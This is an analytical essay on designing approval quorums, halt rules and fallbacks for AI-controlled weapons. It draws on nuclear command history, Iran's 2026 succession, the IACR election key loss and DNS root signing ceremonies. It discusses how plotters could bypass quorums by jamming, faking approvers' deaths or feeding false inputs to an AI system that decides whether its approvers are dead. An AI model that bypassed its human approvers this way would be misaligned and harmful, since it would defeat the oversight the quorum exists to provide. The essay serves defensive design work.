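Under a two-vote rule, if a nuclear attack destroys four of the five centres, the fifth can cast only one of the two votes needed to launch. Blair described the remedy in Time's *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?* If a single rogue crew sent an unauthorized command, he wrote, the missiles would wait "30 minutes or so" to give the other crews a chance to cancel it, and would launch if nobody did.

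An officer whom Wiese interviewed says flatly that one crew cannot launch by itself. The two accounts agree if he meant a crew whose neighbours are alive and can cancel its vote. Otherwise they conflict, and the evidence for the timer rests mainly on Blair. Wiese adds that several centres can override one that tries to inhibit an authorized launch, which prevents a lone saboteur from grounding the squadron. Together the accounts imply these rules, assuming that the crews have the unlock code:

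| What the crews do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Two or more vote to launch, even if another tries to cancel | The missiles launch |
| One votes to launch and another cancels | The missiles stay in their silos |
| One votes to launch and nobody cancels | The missiles launch after about 30 minutes |

No fixed threshold could both stop one rogue crew and let a sole survivor launch, because the first requires a threshold of at least two and the second requires a threshold of one. The half-hour delay resolves this conflict by giving a rogue crew's live neighbours time to object. A sole survivor can still launch because nobody is left to object. In effect, the threshold starts at two and falls to one if everyone else stays silent.

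The scheme assumes that silent crews are dead, which is the weakness of time-outs that Castro and Liskov warned about. On 23 October 2010 the five launch centres of a squadron in Wyoming lost contact with their 50 missiles for 45 minutes. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported the Air Force's explanation, that a failed part had put the centres' routine status queries out of step and jammed the network with traffic. Blair argued that the crews had also lost the power to cancel a launch vote. Since the outage lasted longer than the timer, a rogue vote cast just before the outage would have taken effect before the other crews could cancel it. Security teams can insert safety pins into the missiles by hand, but he thought they could not have reached all 50 silos in time.

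Blair called this a remote, worst-case scenario. A rogue crew would also have needed the unlock code, but such codes have leaked. In 1993, a custodian mishandled the code book aboard an airborne command post, giving unauthorized people access to it. The main lesson of the outage is that the delay must be longer than any communications failure that an enemy could cause or a plotter could wait for, though a longer delay also makes a genuine survivor wait longer to act.

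### Separate thresholds for starting and stopping

Starting and stopping are separate decisions in the launch votes, and a quorum over AI weapons could separate them too. Let m be the number of approvers who must sign an order and h the number needed to halt it, before it takes effect or while the weapons are carrying it out. Politics has examples of this split. South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, and the legislature voted to end it.

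Suppose that an order passes with exactly m signatures. The n − m people who did not sign can then stop it by themselves if

h ≤ n − m.

If five of seven approvers must sign to start an attack and any two can halt it, the two who refused to sign can call off an attack that the other five have ordered. This is useful protection when the five have all read the same false briefing. If six sign, the lone dissenter needs one of them to change their mind. But a halt threshold of two also lets two corrupt members paralyse the force by halting every order. Without the halt rule, they could not do this, because the other five could still approve an attack.

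Raising h to three restores it, but then the two dissenters cannot stop an order alone. To have both properties, a government needs more approvers. If f of them may be corrupt, h must be at least f + 1 to prevent paralysis and at most n − m to protect dissenters, so

m ≤ n − f − 1.

The overlap rule against contradictory orders still requires 2m − n ≥ f + 1. Substituting the largest permitted m gives n ≥ 3f + 3. Protecting against two corrupt approvers therefore takes nine approvers in total, with six needed to sign an order and three to halt one. Allowing for one absentee led to the same numbers. Even with these numbers, if both corrupt approvers always vote to halt, they need only one honest vote, so any order that a single honest approver doubts will stop.

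A low halt threshold suits actions where wrongly going ahead would do more harm than wrongly stopping. It might suit an order to move armed drones into the capital, but it would suit air defence much less, because two bribed officials could switch off a city's protection during an attack.

The halt command must also get through when the control system has failed. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* recounts that in January 1984 a Minuteman crew received a message that one of its missiles was about to launch itself, and security forces rushed to park a truck on the silo lid. Blair explained that when the lid slid aside before lift-off, the truck would, with luck, fall in and crush the missile. The officer in charge later denied any real risk of a launch. The truck was a crude off-switch, but it did not rely on the electronics that appeared to be malfunctioning. An off-switch for AI weapons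 could fail when needed if it sent its command through the same network and software as the attack orders. A separate radio receiver that cut power to the weapons, but not to the engines, would be harder for a faulty or compromised control system to override.

A Minuteman missile has no self-destruct mechanism, so no number of approvers can stop it after launch. A halt threshold is more useful for drones, because they can receive orders in flight.

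### Halts and approvals that expire

One way to limit the damage from a low halt threshold is to make halts temporary. In the seven-member quorum, two approvers might be able to stop an attack for an hour, but it would take three to keep it stopped. Honest dissenters could use the hour to show a colleague what they have found, while two corrupt members could only delay an order. The longer halt gives nobody a new power, because three people could already have blocked the order by refusing to sign it.

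Approvers who had halted an order for an hour could try to halt it again as soon as the hour was up. The rules would therefore have to let each approver halt a given order only once and define when a revised order counted as new. Even a single hour's delay could be enough for an enemy who had bribed two officials and chosen the hour in advance.

Deciding what should happen when the hour ends is harder. If the attack resumes automatically, a plotter can arrest the two dissenters and wait. If the order lapses and needs five fresh signatures, arresting them gains him nothing by itself, but two corrupt members can halt each new order. Automatic resumption is better when the main worry is bribery, and requiring new signatures is better when the main worry is violence against approvers.

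Minuteman missiles have something close to an expiring halt. Every six hours, crews must answer a prompt with what amounts to a stand-down order. If they don't respond within ten minutes, the missiles become ready to accept a launch command from an airborne command post. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* stresses that missing the prompt doesn't launch anything, because the aircraft would still have to send a valid code. The expired halt therefore passes the decision to someone else. The article also quotes Robert Hopkins, a retired Air Force pilot and historian, who says that any other launch centre can answer in the crew's place and that no such aircraft is routinely airborne to respond.

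Approvals also need expiry dates. Blair and colleagues point out that a president who orders a limited nuclear strike may also release extra unlock codes in case communications fail later. The broadest of these, the universal unlock code, would let crews fire all their missiles. If the president then decided against further strikes, the crews would still have the code, and two votes would be enough to launch the rest of a squadron. Replacing the codes often takes a full day at a missile base, and submarines may need days or weeks just to return to port. Approvers of an AI system could avoid this by signing orders that name particular targets and lapse after a few hours, provided an enemy cannot set back the weapons' clocks.

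### When inaction is the disaster

People commonly feel that dangerous machines, including AI systems, should do nothing when approval is missing, late or disputed. This is plainly right for an order to occupy the capital. An incoming nuclear attack severely tests this principle, because the attack could destroy both the weapons and the people who command them before anyone approves a launch.

Blair's timeline for launch on warning, in which the United States fires its silo missiles before Russian warheads arrive, has almost no slack:

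| Minutes after Russian launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the missiles |
| 9–10 | An officer briefs the president on the options |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon sends the launch order |
| 22–27 | US silo missiles launch |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to land |

If a second approver took five minutes, the silo missiles would launch between minutes 27 and 32, as the attacking warheads were landing. A crew that voted alone at minute 22 would have to wait for the timer to run out at about minute 52, so a lone vote could launch only missiles that had survived the attack. Missiles fired from submarines near the US coast would arrive in half the time.

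It doesn't follow that the force should act whenever approval fails to arrive. Let p be the probability that an apparent attack is real, D the extra harm from waiting if it is, and W the harm from acting if it isn't. Waiting is better when

pD < (1 − p)W.

The president should then wait unless p is above W/(D + W). Launching missiles in retaliation does not stop the incoming warheads, so D is mainly the loss of the silo missiles and perhaps of the ability to retaliate at all. W is the harm from a nuclear war begun by mistake. If W is 20 times D, launching makes sense only when the probability of a real attack is above about 95 per cent. False alarms have happened on both sides. According to Blair, warning crews in the two most frightening US cases took eight minutes to cancel the alarm when the protocol allowed three, and their superiors immediately fired them for the delay.

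The argument against waiting is that D may be much larger than it looks. Blair himself thought the US command network would probably collapse within minutes or hours of a first strike, even though submarines could survive for months. If submarine crews never receive an order, waiting may mean never retaliating. An enemy who expects this has more reason to strike first. Senior commanders found absorbing an attack unacceptable, and General Lee Butler, who once headed the strategic forces, said they built a system to push the president toward launching before the first warhead landed.

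Blair drew the opposite conclusion from the same weakness. He wanted to abandon launch on warning and build a command system that could survive an attack, so that a president could safely wait. Inside the government, an official named Odom also advised dropping launch under attack from the war plan, in a document published by the National Security Archive (2019). One of his reasons was that the nuclear explosions it caused could destroy US missiles sent in a later strike. His superiors disregarded the advice. Blair's remedy seems better where it is feasible, because it makes inaction less harmful without making mistaken action more likely. But it is expensive and takes years, and a government in a crisis has to use the command system it already has.

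The calculation gives a different result for purely defensive weapons. If an AI system controls interceptors over a city, D is the destruction of the city and W may be only a wasted interceptor, though W would be much larger near a civilian airport. If D is a thousand times W, the system should fire even when the chance of a real attack is only 0.1 per cent. It is also not always clear what counts as inaction. Drones escorting a convoy must do something when their approvers go silent, and flying home may be worse than staying.

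Using a single default for every order would therefore be a mistake. If the fleet is grounded whenever it loses contact, an enemy who knows this will jam the approvers before attacking. If losing contact frees the fleet to attack, a plotter at home can bypass the approvers by cutting the link. The approvers could limit both dangers by authorizing in advance a few actions for the fleet to take when it loses contact, choosing ones that would do little harm if triggered falsely. Shooting down a missile headed for a city could be on that list, but bombing the launch site should not be.

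## Predelegation, devolution and dead-hand systems

Actions approved in advance must also cover an enemy attack that kills the approvers. If five of seven officials must sign an order and three die in one explosion, nobody can command the weapons until someone fills the empty seats. Since the 1950s, nuclear states have tried to solve this problem by giving commanders authority in advance, naming successors, leaving sealed letters, and building equipment to detect that the leadership is gone. These arrangements all let different or fewer people order a launch after a disaster, so they depend on someone correctly judging that the disaster has happened.

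### Eisenhower's instructions

Predelegation means giving subordinates authority in advance to use under stated conditions. President Eisenhower authorized it for nuclear weapons in May 1957. Under the formerly top-secret instructions, quoted in Feaver and Geers's *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, the armed forces could use nuclear weapons "when the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit a specific decision" by the president or someone empowered to act for him. Between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, up to seven senior commanders held such authority.

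With seven such commanders, an enemy who wanted to prevent retaliation had to silence eight people instead of one. But an order still needed only one person's approval, so any of the seven could start a nuclear war by claiming that he had been unable to reach Washington. Locks could not remove this risk because, as Feaver and Geers point out, a commander who may have to act alone must already hold everything he needs to issue a valid order, including any codes. He can therefore make an unauthorized order look genuine to everyone below him.

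The condition was also open to interpretation, because "clearly" didn't specify how many minutes of failed calls were enough. Eisenhower wrote parts of the instructions himself and asked his defense secretary to brief the commanders so that they would all interpret the instructions the same way. He had reason to worry that they wouldn't. General Curtis LeMay, then head of Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw the Russians massing their planes for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground, even though he would presumably have had time to telephone the president first.

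Much of the record remains secret. A declassified memorandum from October 1968 discusses a plan called Furtherance, which provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China "in the event the President has been killed or cannot be found". President Johnson's advisers recommended allowing a response against either country alone, and answering a conventional attack without nuclear weapons. Their recommendations imply that the existing instructions could have led a commander to destroy China because of a Soviet attack. The United States reportedly planned to revoke some or all of these authorities in 1976, and whether any exist today is not public.

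Feaver and Geers find the case for predelegation much stronger for defensive weapons, which are useful only for a very short time and whose misuse may do less harm. This is consistent with the comparison of harms for interceptors over a city. But the defensive weapons of the 1950s included nuclear air-defence missiles, which would have exploded mainly over the United States and Canada. Allied territory was one of Eisenhower's main concerns about predelegation.

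### Successors and rival presidents

A government can also replace its dead leaders. Under US presidential succession, all the powers of the office pass to the vice president, then to the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and the cabinet. Feaver and Geers doubt this would work fast enough in a nuclear war, which could kill many of the successors at once. Few of the survivors would know the war plans.

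Devolution is narrower because only military command passes from the president to the defense secretary, then to the next most senior officer, and so on. It is also quicker because these people already work in the command system. However, Feaver and Geers doubt that civilian leaders would agree to hand so much power to the military automatically, or that the Supreme Court would necessarily allow it.

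Devolution can also produce "multiple presidents". Suppose the president's aircraft loses contact, and the defense secretary takes command and orders a ceasefire. The president's radio then recovers, and he orders an attack without knowing about the ceasefire. Both men act honestly, and each order looks valid to the units that receive it.

Computer networks commonly address this problem by numbering each period of command. A successor takes a higher number than the person he replaces, and the weapons reject orders that carry a lower one. This protects only the weapons that have received the new number. A plotter could also take over by declaring a new period, so starting one should require a quorum. Predelegation partly avoids the problem because the president remains in command and can take back control when communications return, although Feaver and Geers concede that this would be hard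 in a fast-moving crisis.

### Sealed letters and a bunker

Britain leaves the decision to its prime minister, who makes it in advance in case he or she is killed. Each new prime minister writes a letter of last resort to the commanders of the country's four nuclear missile submarines, for them to open if an attack destroys the government. The letters stay in a safe on board, and officials destroy them unread when the prime minister leaves office. The options are usually described as retaliating, holding fire, joining an allied navy, or leaving the choice to the commander.

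The letter settles the policy in advance, but the commander still has to decide whether the government is gone. According to an often repeated story, which may not be true, one check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. A submarine crew could not tell from silence alone whether transmitters had failed or London had been destroyed. The prime minister also had to choose the policy without knowing who would attack or why.

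The Soviet Union built a more elaborate arrangement called Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand. A dead-hand system releases authority, or acts, when it detects that the leadership has been destroyed. Most of what the public knows about Perimeter rests on interviews that retired Soviet officers and engineers gave after the Cold War, so the details deserve some caution. In their account, officers in a deep bunker received authority to launch only if three conditions held:

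- The leadership had activated the system, presumably during a crisis.
- Sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
- The bunker had lost its links to the General Staff, the military high command.

The officers could then launch command rockets, which would fly across the country transmitting launch orders to the surviving missiles. Several interviewees said planners had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it.

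Each condition guards against a different mistake. Because the system must be activated in advance, a peacetime fault cannot release authority by itself. The sensors prevent the officers from treating a telephone failure as a nuclear attack, and the check on the links stops them from acting while the General Staff can still decide. Such a system is attractive when the normal procedure depends on a few people in one city. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, writes that Russia's present procedure requires the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff to act together.

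### Why silence is not proof of death

Better radios would not fully solve the problem of interpreting silence. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that if messages may be delayed without limit and even one participant may crash, no deterministic protocol can guarantee that every participant still working eventually decides and that all decide the same thing.

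The first step of the proof can be illustrated with seven approvers who must agree to attack or hold. If all seven start out favouring the same option, they must choose it. Switching their starting views from "attack" to "hold" one person at a time must therefore change the outcome at some point. If the person whose switch changes the outcome is dead from the start, the other six never learn his view, so they must reach the same decision either way. At least one of the two starting positions, before and after that switch, can therefore lead to either outcome, depending on who fails and which messages are late.

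The rest of the proof shows that the approvers can remain undecided forever. Whenever a single message would settle the outcome, some order of delivery postpones the decision, even though every message eventually arrives. The group cannot safely wait for a silent member, who may be dead, or go on without him, since he may be alive and about to act on a message the others haven't seen.

The theorem applies when a group must agree on one answer, such as whether the president is dead and the vice president is now in command. It does not prevent anyone from counting five signatures. Protocols that make random choices can also avoid it by finishing with probability one rather than with certainty.

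Military systems usually rely on a timeout, a fixed period of silence after which they presume someone dead. A ten-minute timeout might wrongly count a president as dead when he has only lost contact in a tunnel, but waiting a day could leave the country without a commander for that long. If message delays have no limit, no timeout is long enough to be certain that a silent person is dead.

Sensors supply evidence from outside the communications network, but they also make errors. Suppose three sensors monitor a capital for nuclear explosions. During a crisis, each has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 10 per cent chance of missing a real strike, and their errors are independent.

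| Sensors needed to release authority | Chance of a false release | Chance of missing a real strike |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 3% | 0.1% |
| Any two | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 27% |

Choosing how many sensors must agree involves the same trade-off as choosing how many of the officials they monitor must approve. Requiring two of three sensors looks like the best choice here, but these figures assume that errors are accidental and independent. If all three sensors report through one computer, an intruder who controls it can produce a false release whichever rule the government has chosen.

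### Iran after the strike of 28 February 2026

The killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, tested succession and predelegation together, though with conventional weapons. US and Israeli strikes killed him on the first day of the war. The National (2026) reported that they also killed the defence minister, the army chief of staff and the head of the Revolutionary Guards, an elite force with its own navy and air force. Israel said it had killed 40 commanders that day, according to Straight Arrow News' *Who rules Iran next?*

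Iran's constitution provides for a temporary council of the president, the head of the judiciary and a representative of the Guardian Council, a body of jurists. The temporary council formed the next day. The Assembly of Experts, a body of 88 clerics, chooses the permanent successor. In 1989 it replaced Iran's first supreme leader in less than a day (Edwards, 2026, *Who's running Iran now that the supreme leader is dead?*), but this time it took eight days.

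The Assembly needs two-thirds of its members present, or 59 of 88, so 30 absences can prevent a decision. On 3 March Israel bombed an Assembly building in Qom. According to the Washington Examiner's *Iran’s Assembly of Experts bombed during election to decide next supreme leader* (2026), Israeli media claimed that the air force had chosen to attack while members were meeting. The Iranian news agency Fars denied that any session was under way there, according to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea's *Ο Μοτζταμπά Χαμενεΐ, νέος ανώτατος θρησκευτικός ηγέτης του Ιράν* (2026), which adds that the Assembly met online. A journalist in Iran cited by The Jerusalem Post thought that deaths or injuries among the members could have left the Assembly without a quorum until further notice.

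On 8 March the Assembly chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba. Iran International's *Cleric says some Assembly members not informed of meeting* (2026) reports what one member told state television. He said that more than two-thirds of members attended a meeting in Qom, that almost 85 per cent of those present voted for Mojtaba, and that some members who were in the city had not heard about the meeting. Fear of another strike would explain telling as few people as possible, but whoever sends the invitations can also leave out likely opponents and still reach the quorum.

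The Guards had been launching missiles and drones at Israel and Gulf states since the day Khamenei died, without waiting for a new leader (Gambrell, Metz and colleagues, 2026, *Iran’s Assembly of Experts picks 56-year-old Mojtaba Khamenei as next Supreme Leader*). Their "mosaic" doctrine gives each of Iran's 31 provinces a Guards headquarters that can fight if it loses contact with Tehran. Reuters (2026) reported that the Guards had delegated authority far down the ranks before the attack. A deputy defence minister said that each figure in the command structure had named successors three ranks deep.

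The clearest public evidence about standing orders comes from Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi. He told Al Jazeera that military units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were acting on general instructions given in advance. According to Mishra's *‘Not our choice’*, he said an attack on the port of Duqm in Oman, which was then mediating between Iran and the United States, "was not our choice". He also said the leadership had told the armed forces to be careful about their targets.

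Araghchi's account that units acted alone may be true, but a government that wanted to hit its neighbours without taking the blame would have reason to say the same. The firing itself doesn't settle the question, since an analyst quoted in RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses* took the barrages as a sign that command and control still worked. Another analyst in the same article described the mosaic as a way for provincial units to resist an invader, which doesn't explain who chose targets abroad. CAPSS (2026), an Indian think tank, describes provincial commands with their own missile stocks and predelegated authority, which would explain who chose them if that is accurate.

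Stopping the attacks seems to have been harder than continuing them. On 7 March President Masoud Pezeshkian, one of three members of the temporary council, said that Iran had halted its attacks on Gulf Arab states. Saudi Arabia replied that the attacks had continued during and after his speech. The order to stop may not have reached the units, the Guards may have ignored it, or Pezeshkian may have misled his neighbours.

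Iran may have predelegated the decision to stop fighting in its previous war with Israel, in June 2025. Khamenei was cut off from the country's security council when Iran accepted a ceasefire, according to AGSI, a research institute on the Gulf states. Araghchi later said that the council already had Khamenei's authorization. Iran International also quotes him as saying that the leadership had decided in advance to stop if the other side did. Any government that authorizes attacks in advance would be wise to authorize an end to them in advance too.

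The new leader then became nearly impossible to observe. Reuters' *Iran’s Guards Seize Wartime Power, Blunting Supreme Leader’s Role* (2026) cited insiders who said he had been badly wounded, communicated through aides from the Guards or limited audio links, and mostly endorsed decisions that generals had made. A Pakistani official said that Iran sometimes took two to three days to reply in peace talks. In July the public still did not know where the leader was, according to Hafezi and McDowall's *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (2026). In early August he appointed new military leaders, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Militant Republic of Iran* (2026). The appointments show that orders still go out in his name, but outsiders can't tell from them how much of the choice was his, because the aides who carry an unseen leader's messages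 can also invent them.

### Does early delegation make war more likely?

Arceneaux argues that letting lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis makes nuclear war more likely, even if neither side crosses the other's declared red lines. He classifies command systems by whether they delegate the ability to launch in peacetime, early in a crisis or late in one. Peacetime delegation creates a constant risk of accidents and unauthorized launches.

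States that delegate early in a crisis, which Arceneaux says include Russia and North Korea, face different dangers. Preparing the weapons may look like preparing to attack. Officers gain influence just as political leaders are trying to calm things down, and control changes hands when everyone is least certain what is happening. Arceneaux therefore considers late delegation the safest for preventing escalation, but he concedes that it may leave a state unable to respond to a first strike.

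The deterrence argument for delegation starts from that concession. If an enemy believes that killing a few leaders will prevent retaliation, it has a strong reason to kill them early in a crisis. Delegation removes that reason. A leader who trusts the fallback can also wait when a warning is doubtful, and some of the retired Soviet officers defended Perimeter on this ground. Araghchi made the conventional version of the argument in March 2026, when he told Al Jazeera that although the supreme leader had been killed, "the system continued to work" and replaced him (Dawn, 2026).

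A fallback can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so the system could reassure Soviet leaders but could do little to deter American ones. Iran's doctrine had been public for years, but it did not prevent the strike on Khamenei. This is only one case, and the attackers may have been willing to risk conventional retaliation but not a nuclear response.

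The two arguments apply best to different forces. The crew of a submarine that can hide for weeks has time to confirm that the government is gone, so authority to retaliate after a long silence adds relatively little pressure to fire. Early delegation is much more dangerous for missiles near a front line, which an enemy may overrun within hours, because the officer who commands them has a reason to use his authority before he knows what has happened.

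### Promises of human control

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was a political commitment, not a treaty, and included no means of verification. Its current status is uncertain, particularly on the American side, where Biden left office two months later. The Senate committee's draft would go further by banning AI in nuclear launch decisions under US law.

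Human control is also a weaker requirement than it sounds. Eisenhower's predelegation would arguably satisfy it, and so would Perimeter, since according to the interviews officers in the bunker made the final choice. To address the danger of a fallback, a commitment would have to specify how many people must decide, and who or what may declare that the normal decision-makers are dead. The power to declare this matters because an AI system that never chose to launch anything could still cause a launch by wrongly reporting the president's death.

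### Attacks on the fallback

Anyone who can fake or cause the condition that triggers a fallback can use its lower approval threshold. Suppose that five of seven approvers must normally authorize an attack by an AI-controlled drone fleet, but any two can do so after an hour without contact with the others. Two conspirators could jam the other five's communications for an hour, arrest them, or send the fleet a false report of their deaths. They would no longer need to recruit three colleagues.

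To protect against f corrupt approvers, a government therefore needs a fallback threshold of at least f + 1, the same minimum as for the normal threshold. With seven approvers, two of them corrupt, the minimum is three. Lowering the threshold from five to three after an hour still helps, because an order can then pass even if both corrupt approvers refuse to sign and two honest ones are dead. But it also lets two separate groups of three issue contradictory orders, so the fallback should cover only actions that do little harm if they conflict, such as intercepting missiles or withdrawing.

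Another option is to keep the threshold at five and name deputies who take over the seats of dead approvers, much as Iran's commanders named successors. This creates a different weakness, because an attacker who knows of a corrupt deputy can give him a seat by killing his superior.

Suppose each person independently has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt. With seven approvers and no deputies, the chance that at least five are corrupt is about 0.02 per cent. If each approver has three deputies, the chance that at least five of the seven seats have a corrupt person somewhere in line rises to about 5 per cent. An attacker would still have to identify the corrupt people and kill everyone ahead of them. Deputies improve liveness, but a government should vet them as carefully as the approvers and keep their names secret.

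An AI system that carries out orders should not also decide whether its approvers are dead. If it misinterprets missing messages, it could stop requiring the normal quorum, and an intruder who controls what it receives could make it do the same. A separate group of people, with its own communications and no power to order an attack, could confirm the deaths. Several of them would have to agree, and if they died too, the fleet would have to stay within its narrow list of approved actions.

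## Lost keys in the IACR election of 2025 and the DNS root

A quorum can fail even when every approver is alive and willing to sign, if one of them has lost a key. This happened in November 2025 to the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a society of researchers who study such schemes. The association was electing three directors and four officers, with voting scheduled from 13 October to 14 November (IACR, 2025). The election used Helios, an online system that encrypts each ballot and lets anyone check the count. The three members of the election committee served as trustees, each holding part of the secret needed to decrypt the result.

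One of the three trustees, Moti Yung, lost his private key and could not decrypt his part. The association called the loss an honest mistake and said that nobody could now obtain the result, in a statement circulated by Gutmann (2025) in *When your security is too secure*. It voided the election and started a new one at once, according to heise online's *WTF*. This time any two of the three trustees could decrypt the result, and all of them had to follow a set procedure for handling keys. Yung resigned as a trustee. Turner reported that his replacement would be Michel Abdalla, the association's president, whose own post was one of the seven up for election.

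### Why Helios needed every key

Each Helios trustee generates a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The system combines the public keys into one, which voters use to encrypt their ballots. Decrypting the result requires all the secret keys. Benaloh and colleagues had warned before the election that this method is even more fragile than giving one person the only key, because the loss of any trustee's key prevents the count.

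They also described a simple remedy. Three trustees sit around a table, and each gives a copy of his key to the person on his left. Any two of them then hold all three keys between them, which makes a two-of-three quorum without any new software. (The trick doesn't produce a three-of-four quorum, because two trustees sitting opposite each other would hold all four keys.)

Copies of keys also create a danger. Voters are likely to blame a failed count on the organizer more than on the volunteer who lost a key, so Benaloh and colleagues think organizers have a strong incentive to obtain copies of every key. In a 2022 election in Franklin County, Idaho, the administrator kept the trustees' devices in safes, along with thumb drives that held their keys. The trustees' fingerprints unlocked the devices, but the copies made the trustees much less important.

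Losing a decryption key is also harder to recover from than losing a signing key. The IACR could not re-encrypt ballots that its members had already cast. An approver who loses the key he signs drone orders with can get a new one and sign then, if the order can wait. But whoever loads the new key into the drones could also load an impostor's key.

### What the two-of-three rule gave up

The association had wanted to ensure that no two trustees could collude to learn the result or read individual votes. Under the new rule, any two trustees can do so, as a reader noted in the comments on Schneier's (2025) report of the change, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. Two corrupt Helios trustees still could not falsify the count, because anyone can check it. But if any two approvers could authorize an order to a government AI, two corrupt approvers could forge one.

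Suppose that each trustee has a 2 per cent chance of losing his key, independently of the others. A three-of-three scheme works only if all three keep theirs, so it fails with probability

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%.

A two-of-three scheme fails only if at least two trustees lose their keys:

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%.

Suppose each trustee also has a 2 per cent chance of being corrupt. Under three-of-three, an order can be forged only if all three are corrupt, which has a probability of 0.02³, or 0.0008 per cent. Under two-of-three, any two corrupt trustees can forge an order, and the probability rises to 0.12 per cent.

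| Rule | Too many keys lost | Enough corrupt trustees to forge |
|---|---|---|
| Three of three | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
| Two of three | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Three of four | 0.23% | 0.003% |
| Three of five | 0.008% | 0.008% |

Moving from three-of-three to two-of-three makes failure through lost keys about 50 times less likely and forgery about 150 times more likely. Because lost keys were by far the larger risk, the change prevents 49 failures for every forgery it allows, so it is worthwhile unless a forgery does more than 49 times as much harm as a failure. Two-of-three seems reasonable for a learned society, which can rerun a failed vote with a month's delay. But a forged order to send armed drones into the capital could easily do more than 49 times as much harm as a delayed one.

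The 2 per cent figures are only an illustration. Whatever the true figures, the IACR could have tolerated a lost key and kept its original aim by adding a fourth trustee and still requiring three. It may not have done so because its bylaws made the three members of the election committee the trustees.

### How the DNS root is signed

The domain name system (DNS) turns names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. Its top level, the root zone, is a file that lists where to look up names with endings such as .org and .uk. Since 2010 the root zone has carried digital signatures, which let computers detect forged answers. The US company Verisign signs the file with working keys. IANA, part of the body that coordinates internet names (ICANN), signs Verisign's keys with a more closely guarded key. It usually does this at four ceremonies a year, each of which produces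 signatures for three months. If IANA's signatures expired, computers that check them would begin to reject genuine answers.

IANA holds these ceremonies at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Each has a full set of equipment, including tamper-resistant devices that sign with the guarded key without revealing it. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven crypto officers to activate a device. The officers come from separate organizations and must not be affiliated with IANA, ICANN or Verisign. Each site has its own seven officers, for a total of 14, as described in The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020).

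The card that an officer uses to activate the device stays in a deposit box at the site, and the officer carries a key to the box. Opening the box also takes a second key, according to a message quoted in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* (Kisteleki, 2020). Three corrupt officers therefore could not sign anything without the site's staff, who would have to let them in.

IANA's policy sets the PIN for every card to 11223344. IANA publishes this PIN, so nobody can mistake it for a real safeguard. The protection comes from the boxes, the safes, the auditors and a public video stream. The all-zero code that Blair described in the Minuteman force was similarly simple, but the defense secretary believed that it was a real safeguard.

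Three of seven is also less than a majority, so two separate groups of officers could approve contradictory signatures. IANA can accept this because the officers meet in one room, follow a script and watch each other. A government whose approvers signed from different cities would need a higher threshold.

A separate quorum can restore the guarded key if the devices fail. Each site keeps encrypted backups, and seven other representatives hold shares of the key that decrypts them. Any five shares are enough. These recovery holders cannot sign by themselves because the backups stay inside the sites. The higher threshold makes sense because anyone who secretly rebuilt the guarded key could use it without any officers.

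Because of that higher threshold, losing three shares makes recovery impossible, whereas activation becomes impossible only after five are lost. IANA therefore requires every recovery holder to prove once a year that he still has his share. The IACR could have run a similar test just before voting opened. This would have revealed an earlier loss while the trustees could still generate new keys, but it would not have helped if Yung lost his key during the vote.

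### The jammed safe

On 11 February 2020, the day before a key-signing ceremony in El Segundo, IANA staff found that one of the two safes would not open. *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe* (Schneier, 2020) reports that part of the lock had failed to retract, and that the repair would take so long that IANA had to give up the backup date as well. The officers had already flown in. A locksmith drilled for 20 hours while staff took turns guarding the site, and the ceremony took place about three days late. The Register called it the first delay in ten years.

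Having seven officers did not prevent this, because all of them depended on the same safe. A quorum of seven approvers who must all use one building, one network or one brand of card reader has the same weakness. IANA's remedy was its second site, a complete replica in Culpeper. Davies (2020), in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, told users that the ceremony might move there if the repair took too long.

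IANA also had plenty of time to absorb the three-day delay. Its *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists the delayed ceremony as signing keys for the second quarter of 2020, which began 45 days later.

### The pandemic ceremony

The next ceremony was due in Culpeper in April, when most of the officers could not travel. Having spare officers helps when absences are independent. If each of the seven has a 20 per cent chance of missing a ceremony, fewer than three will attend only about 0.5 per cent of the time. A pandemic is a common-cause failure that can keep all seven at home at once, and this one also threatened to close both sites.

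IANA (2020) had designed the sites so that staff could operate them in a disaster without the minimum number of officers, but it had not defined exactly when they could do so. Whoever declared a disaster could therefore bypass the outside check. Staff considered drilling open the officers' boxes, as they had already done for two officers who resigned. They also asked whether the root might have to go back to being unsigned.

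They chose a less drastic method and moved the ceremony to El Segundo, near where they lived. Four officers, one more than the threshold, sent their box keys by secure mail in tamper-evident bags, and four staff members stood in for them. The officers watched a video stream to confirm that each bag arrived unopened and could raise concerns over a private chat. An outside auditor also watched remotely. According to Kühne, IANA postponed less urgent work, such as replacing officers.

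The ceremony formally met the three-of-seven rule, but employees of the organization the rule was meant to constrain held all the keys in the room. If those employees had conspired, the remote officers might have seen it but could not have taken their keys back. The arrangement was probably acceptable for a routine signature that anyone could inspect. It would be much riskier for a secret military order, because an official who lends his key to a minister's aide cannot be sure what the aide will sign.

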